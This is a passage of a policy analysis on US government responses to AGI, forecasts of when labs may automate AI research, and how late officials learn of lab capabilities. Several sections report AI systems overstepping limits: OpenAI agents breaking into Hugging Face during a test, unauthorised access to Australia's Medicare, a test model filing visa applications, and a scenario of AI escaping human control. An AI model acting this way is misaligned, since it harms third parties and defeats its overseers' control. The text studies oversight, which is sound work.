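The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for its members to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). They commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

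That same week the Force's leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and other problems. It could give officials earlier warning, but it would depend on the labs' own reports.

The new term spread in November. On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department offered to guard the companies' technology and did not suggest that the state might run it. Later that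 month the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. It said that the mission had not changed and that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In a White House statement carried by CNA (2026), the companies accepted dates for several promises. The following calendar lists those dates and two deadlines that the government had already set for itself.

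| Date | Who | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies | An internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and a published process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | The six companies | Minimum standards for internal controls, and, as an aim, a first meeting of an independent board committee |
| 31 January 2027 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | A report to Congress on the steering committee's findings about advanced AI and AGI |
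| 12 February 2027, counting from 15 October | Super Intelligence Force | The end of its 120 days |

The companies' controls are supposed to stop models from gaining access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". This concern about AI acting on its own goes beyond the cyber defence goals of June. Officials also repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, so someone in government had evidently examined what the newest systems could do in mathematics. But the statement set no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

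### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count in which at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the morning after the election, put the possible Democratic totals at 56 Senate and 261 House seats. Hashim thought the result would make strong AI legislation much more likely, even though AI had not decided people's votes.

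From January 2027 Democrats will control committees and subpoenas. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings on safety incidents and model testing early in the year. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five labs to report such incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Binding law will be harder to achieve, because even Hashim's totals would leave the party four votes short of overcoming a Senate filibuster, and 11 Senate and 29 House votes short of overriding a veto. The administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Trump as saying he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

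Some of the new majority want to go much further than testing. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda on the first day. A legislator who wants this probably thinks very powerful AI could arrive soon, but she may not want the state to build it, and a ban would make a government AGI project illegal along with the private ones. The elections therefore gave more power to people alarmed about AI, but did not necessarily bring a state takeover closer.

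Voters may have affected the timing of AGI more directly. Hashim counts more than 30 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, and cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. If computing power is a bottleneck, local opposition could delay AGI even though no official has recognised its stakes. The size of any delay is uncertain, because analysts still expect AI investment to remain strong in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

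### Which beliefs officials have acted on

The evidence of US recognition is strongest for cyber risk. Trump reversed himself on pre-release testing after Mythos, and officials restricted a commercial product because they thought its safeguards could fail. Both actions had political or commercial drawbacks, but neither required any view on AGI.

Officials state their belief in *competition with China* more often than any other, and they have given up less to act on it, because it mostly leads them to do what they and much of the industry already wanted to do, build quickly and avoid regulation. The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy* argues that the White House sees any slowdown or strict domestic rule as a concession to Beijing. A more demanding test of the belief is whether officials force the labs to guard their models against Chinese spies. Congress told the National Security Agency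 to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage in the same defence act that created the AGI committee, Lawfare notes, but labs don't have to follow guidance.

Concern about *loss of control*, the danger that AI systems act against their makers' intentions, entered official work only in the autumn. It appears in the Force's review of model control and in the December milestones. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the president doesn't share this concern and maintains that AI development cannot be held back. His staff can collect incident reports without his agreement, but they would need it to stop a training run.

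Evidence that officials see *AGI as a shift in state power* comes mainly from Congress: the text of section 1535, Banks's letter, and the advice of the US-China commission. Evidence from the executive branch consists of phrases such as Trump's remark about the balance of power. No official has publicly moved money from another programme, accepted a legal fight or delayed a release on the grounds that whoever has AGI could dominate other states. Officials have acted less on this belief than on any other the takeover forecast relies on, even though it is the most important one for the forecast.

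### Has recognition arrived, or only its vocabulary?

One can argue that the US government has recognised the stakes of AGI. In under a year the administration went from rejecting oversight of frontier models to intervening in a release, and then put the head of US intelligence in charge of AI policy. The Cairo Review concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway", and reads a reference to "potential nationalization" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as an early sign of contingency planning. The refusal to regulate is compatible with recognition, because Trump's advisers may have understood what AGI would mean and judged that private labs offer the best chance of getting it before China. Their most important plans would also be secret.

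The opposite argument starts with the term "super intelligence", which since 29 September has been the administration's name for all AI, including the chatbots on soldiers' computers. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, and Engadget calls the change needless and confusing. The change also makes official language less useful as evidence, because an official who spoke of superintelligence before the order probably meant something more powerful than existing AI, while one who used the word afterwards might mean a fraud-detection program.

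The same argument applies to how officials have allocated money and staff. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, more than three years after it received the task, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That office has nothing to do with taking over a lab, so its vacancies are weak evidence about AGI, but they suggest that an office can have a new mandate or name for years without enough staff to make it effective.

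The second argument fits the public record better. Cyber risk, China policy and ordinary enthusiasm for the industry can explain nearly everything the executive branch did in 2026. They explain section 1535 and Banks's letter least well, but both of those came from Congress. Some legislators and advisers had recognised much of what is at stake, but the officials who could order a takeover had not visibly done so by early December, so *R* probably still lay ahead, unless it had occurred in secret.

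Yet the work on cyber risk could shorten *L*. Officials now have a route to unreleased models, contacts inside six companies and the beginnings of an incident-reporting system, all of which they would need in a takeover. The Pentagon's report and the Force's conclusions, both due early in 2027, will also give better evidence of what officials believe. If either addresses who should command an American lab's AGI and names someone to prepare for it, the case that the government has recognised the stakes will be much stronger. Another set of voluntary standards would barely change that case.

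## When a private lab might reach AGI

In November 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Earlier that year, the median forecast from an expert panel was that AGI would arrive in 2050. The two groups disagree about the pace of progress, but they are also predicting different events. Any date for AGI therefore needs a stated level of capability that counts as arrival.

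### Three markers

The broadest marker is AI that matches professionals across all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong track records. Under its demanding version of this marker, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), AGI must outperform a top-10% professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

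The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two narrower markers. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful for programming that the leading lab would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. A *superhuman AI researcher* automates AI research as a whole, and a company would rather rely on such systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

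A government concerned with power should mainly watch the automation of AI research. Once AI can do that work, a lab's progress no longer depends on how many talented people it can hire, and decisive capability could soon follow. This could happen before AI is good at law or accounting, so a government that waited for AI to match professionals in every office job might react only after the balance of power had begun to shift.

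Automated coding would probably come earlier and so give a longer warning, but the warning would be ambiguous. An AI that wrote all of a lab's code might speed up its research only modestly, because someone would still have to decide which experiments are worth running, and the lab would still need computing power to run them. Officials watching for research automation may not see it, because it happens inside the labs.

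### METR's time horizon

Many of the forecasts of early AGI started from the 50% time horizon, a measurement by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon's doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. Both estimates were longer than METR's figure since 2024, but down from five and a half months.

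Such differences in doubling time matter over a long extrapolation. The horizon has to double 5.6 times to go from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of about 2,000, which takes 23 months at four months per doubling and 31 months at five and a half. The forecast also depends on the horizon chosen as the end point. In April Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

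METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizon of the strongest models. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, and the best models have reached the longest tasks it has. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

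The human times are also uncertain, because few people tried some of the tasks and nobody succeeded at others, but METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would make any predicted date about five months too early or too late.

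In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in the horizon at short task lengths is therefore weak evidence about its growth at longer ones.

By August the AI Futures Project had added a different measure, *coding uplift*, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the labs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because, they wrote, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In their simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months,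 and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The starting value is disputed. An earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey gave an average of 4.

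Taking all their evidence together, Kokotajlo gave a median date for an automated coder of November 2027, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland left a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

### The November forecasts

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, in which its staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's internal capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next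 12 months, but had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by perhaps two to three times to double the overall rate of progress. Better algorithms in turn require computing power to test ideas as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses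 that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic staff who use its best internal model estimate their own productivity gain at about twelve times.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. Their simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

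Even some people who share their alarm think their timelines are too short. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

OpenAI's public goal falls between these dates. The company says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI gives no probability of meeting this target.

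Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* interprets this as 2028 or 2029; as recently as December 2025 he had given a range of five to ten years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026). He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments take the technology more seriously, which gives officials a reason to discount that language.

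Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary with its definition. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they do, the median date is 2050.

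### The case for slower progress

The best evidence for slower progress comes from real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI could complete there were far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The gap was also widening, because from June to October the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolated. Naam argues that the gap exists because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

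Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found something similar when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capability index. Human review can also hold back the gains. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to check all the code.

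METR's headline figure for AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic is less solid than it looks. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

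This matters for the November forecasts because METR's report was the largest influence on them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Cotra all revised or argued for short dates within a week of its publication, so their agreement adds little independent support. The AI Futures Project had also overestimated the speed of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%.

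Labs could also go more slowly by choice, as Amodei urged in September. The AI Futures dates exclude a deliberate slowdown of that kind.

However, forecasters who expected slow progress have recently been less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The panel also gave its date of 2050 before METR's investigation. Much of the apparent acceleration is in models that Anthropic has not released, so tests of public models could miss it.

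Both sides may be right about what they measured. AI could be speeding up well-specified research tasks at Anthropic while still failing at much ordinary office work. In that case, AI research could be automated years before AI matches professionals generally. The evidence from real work therefore counts more strongly against the early arrival of AI that matches professionals than against the early automation of research. It still counts against both, because research also includes vague problems and judgements that no test can score. Automated research in 2027 is plausible enough to plan for, but too uncertain to treat as the expected case.

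### GPT-6 Astra and the missing moment of arrival

AGI may also arrive without anyone agreeing that it has. In September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed his audience to the AGI era and predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", adding that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

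Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived, without defining it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such announcements confuse the debate before anyone has settled what the term means. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he also thought Astra did not meet the conventional definitions.

Test results did not settle whether Astra was AGI. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, which erase its reasoning after each move, and 99.9% with software that preserved that reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that even the higher score did not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound. To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, a system has to work with a high degree of autonomy and do most economically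 valuable jobs better than people. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows, Astra scored 41.4%.

An official who planned to act when AGI was announced would have heard two announcements in September and had good reason to ignore both. She might later ignore a better-supported announcement because she had become used to hearing them.

A numerical marker is better, but even specialists with a written definition could disagree by months about whether a lab had passed it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had.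 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold as of mid-July. To act on time, governments would have to choose a marker in advance and decide how much evidence is enough.

### Three dates for *A*

The dates below are for comparison with government response times. Where a forecast gives a range, the table uses the end of the range. The dates mark different milestones, so the gap between the first and last is partly due to differing definitions. The short-timeline date can also stand for broader AGI at roughly even odds, since AI Futures gives a 35–65% chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028.

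| Case | Date for *A* | Forecast | Marker | Condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | December 2027 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that automates AI research | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown; relies heavily on METR's report |
| Middle | December 2029 | Demis Hassabis, October 2026 (Tom's Guide) | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | One lab leader's estimate, with no probability attached |
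| Long | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 (Lee) | AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median if AGI arrives before 2100; older than METR's report |

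## How late a government learns what a lab has built

A marker for AGI helps a government only if officials find out when a lab has passed it. The strongest models exist inside the labs first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that labs have growing reasons to keep their best systems in *internal deployment*, meaning available only to the organisation that developed them. A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer when used for that research than when sold as a product, and rivals cannot learn from a model they have no access to.

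The *information delay* is the time between a capability appearing inside a lab and someone with authority learning of it. If officials will believe in AGI only when they see it, the delay shortens the time they have to act after it is built. Officials who already recognised the stakes would lose less of that time, because they could prepare without knowing exactly how far each lab had got.

### Where the time goes

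The information has to pass through five steps.

1. The capability appears, during training or afterwards.
2. The lab notices it.
3. The lab tells a government agency.
4. The agency understands what the capability means.
5. The agency tells someone with authority to act.

A lab can notice a capability quickly. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable, and it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company also concluded that Mythos fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

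OpenAI took longer to assess Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out a "critical" level, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-five days later, OpenAI confirmed that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). A critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Research ability is probably harder to assess than hacking, because an exploit either works or doesn't.

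Some of a model's behaviour appears only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks and says that limited internal use had exposed failures that tests had missed. Staff had already used the same model for mathematics, and OpenAI credits that work with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026).

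Government testers then get little time to understand a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists published testing times, which the blogger miclchen collected with an AI model's help and only spot-checked. On that list, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and its British counterpart had three working days. The EU's code of practice for AI developers recommends at least 20 business days for most such tests. METR needed 11 weeks for its investigation at Anthropic, even with access to the company's staff and data.

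### From internal use to release

A government that learned about models only when the public did would be months behind. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April, but gave access only to selected partners. The public got a safer version in June, Axios reports, more than three months after the first internal use. OpenAI had already tested Astra when it announced the model on 7 August, and released it on 3 September, so the gap was at least 27 days.

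The figures for 2025 are also minimums, because they start when an outside tester received the model. According to miclchen, METR had a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, and British officials began testing Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before its release in November. Some earlier gaps were longer. Stix and colleagues cite six months for GPT-4 and more than a year for Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-cloning system. One to four months is a fair estimate for recent leading models, but the typical gap could be longer, because labs rarely disclose when internal use began.

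The faster AI improves, the larger the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and a public model that is a fixed time behind it. If the public model is 42 days behind, the internal model's METR time horizon would be about 1.3 times as long as the public one's if horizons double every four months, and about 2.6 times as long if they double every month.

The gap may also widen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites Safe Superintelligence, a lab that plans to release nothing before superintelligence. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that labs would sell weaker copies and keep the full model. Interviewees also mentioned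 pressures towards openness, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long a lab can take to notice and report what its systems have done. On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

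The other incident concerned access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The company had learned of the access in August, so it took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A rule requiring OpenAI to report the access within 72 hours of learning about it would have removed only part of this delay, because the deadline would still have fallen at least 47 days after the access.

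The two incidents are better evidence of how well labs monitor their own systems than of how fast a lab would report AGI. For a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI did not know that its agents had carried it out, although METR later found that about 700 of them had joined in. AGI might be reported more slowly than a break-in, because a new capability may harm nobody when it appears, leaving no victim to raise the alarm. Reporting it could also reveal a company's most valuable secret, which an incident report usually doesn't. But labs test for new capabilities, so they may notice one sooner than an intrusion nobody expected. They may also report early. Before it had finished assessing Astra, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the model's release.

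### What governments see by right and by consent

Policymakers know particularly little about systems that labs use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The US government mostly sees unreleased models only when labs agree to show them. The 30-day access in Trump's June order is voluntary, and in August labs still did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models, Axios reported. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system is for problems such as hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), according to Stan. A lab whose model had learned to automate research without causing any such problem might therefore have nothing to report.

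State and EU laws entitle officials to some information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | Deadline for incident reports | What officials do not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The underlying test data, or a register of the labs the law covers |
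| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, through the same kind of quarterly summary | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | The underlying test data, or a register of internal systems (labs themselves must register) |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the lab uses the system in the EU | Labs must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Detailed reports on a model before it goes on the market |

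New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a reporting law, SB 315.

The quarterly summaries are the closest thing to a routine report on what labs have built, but they could arrive too late. A model that starts work just after one summary may not appear in the next for three months. If decisive capability followed AGI by four months, the government would have one month left. The summaries go to state officials, who in California may pass them to the federal government but don't have to.

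Labs have a lot of discretion over what they report. Both state laws require them to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Labs also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a lab assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March it could be much more capable, yet the lab might have judged each change too small to report.

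The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand code and model weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying systems that break its rules would not apply to systems that a lab never releases.

Officials would learn more about automated research if labs made more specific disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs report how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much computing power goes to running internal models. It also recommends reporting benchmark results at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Labs could give the sensitive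 details only to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. An official who saw human review shrinking while internal computing grew would have good reason to ask whether the lab was automating its research.

### The 2024 study of emergency preparedness

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control after speeding up AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, and people use a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. The researchers analysed these scenarios themselves and did not run an exercise with officials.

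The loss-of-control scenario is the most relevant to a lab that reaches AGI. In it, a company builds a new model that speeds up its research tenfold. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact. National security officials have heard of intelligence explosions but consider them a low priority. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists.

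The study concluded that lab employees would be among the first to see the danger, and that the government might hear of it late or not at all. Even under Biden's 2023 order, labs had no duty to report a dangerous capability they noticed during development, outside a formal safety test. Since Trump revoked the order, federal officials have been entitled to even less information.

Warnings could also stall inside the government. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. The study gives weaker support for these problems than for the gap in the reporting rules, because its scenario assumed confused employees and distracted officials. It recommended regular interviews with lab employees, perhaps monthly, a hotline with trained staff, and government auditors inside the labs. METR's investigation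 at Anthropic shows that interviews can produce useful information, at least when the company cooperates.

### Faster informal routes

Officials may learn about a model sooner than they would through formal channels. Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned them about Fable 5, and the concern reached senior members of the administration without Anthropic having to report it. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud providers will become something like regulators, because labs increasingly depend on a few of them for training, security monitoring and serving customers. Intelligence services can also learn about models by using them, as the National Security Agency reportedly did with Mythos.

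Current and former employees may know the most. Some researchers interviewed about automated AI research expected insiders to leak milestones. California's law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but New York's has no such provision. Wasil and colleagues write that officials could also monitor online forums and watch for sudden large purchases of AI hardware.

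These routes are less dependable than a legal duty. Amazon's warning was about a way around a finished product's safeguards. A cloud company might not recognise that a customer's private computing work is automated research. A former employee may know exactly what the lab has built, but she still has to convince an official.

The information delay could be a matter of days if the government has a well-placed informant. Through formal channels, it would more likely be one to four months, or longer if the lab conceals its progress. If a lab automated AI research in December 2027, the short-timeline date for *A*, officials who relied on those channels would probably find out between January and April 2028.

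## How long new laws take, and what existing powers allow

If officials learned in early 2028 that a lab had automated AI research, they would need legal power over the lab. They could ask Congress for a new law or use the president's existing powers. Congress usually takes years to pass a law of this kind, although it has acted within weeks of a disaster. A president can sign an order in a day, but existing presidential powers mostly apply to a lab's finished models, not to its decisions about what to train next.

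### Laws that took years

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind frontier labs build, applied only from August 2025. Under the original timetable, the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026. Part of the delay was because the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the negotiators spent much of the next year arguing about how to cover them.

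In June 2020, American senators introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories. Congress put the programme into the annual defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021, but did not fund it until the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. This took 26 months, even though the measure offered companies money, had support in both parties and addressed a shortage voters could see. The Commerce Department finalised its first award about 25 months after Biden signed the act.

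Bills to regulate AI have moved even more slowly. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a safety bill in November 2023 and were revising it with Ted Cruz nearly three years later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* reported on 10 September 2026 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Five days later, senators were still debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

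The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving the government a say over training. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her changes would make the bill more relevant to AGI, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

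A new law could also make a government takeover harder. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains. If Congress passed the bill, a president would have fewer ways to stop a training run than he has now.

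All bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Laws that took weeks

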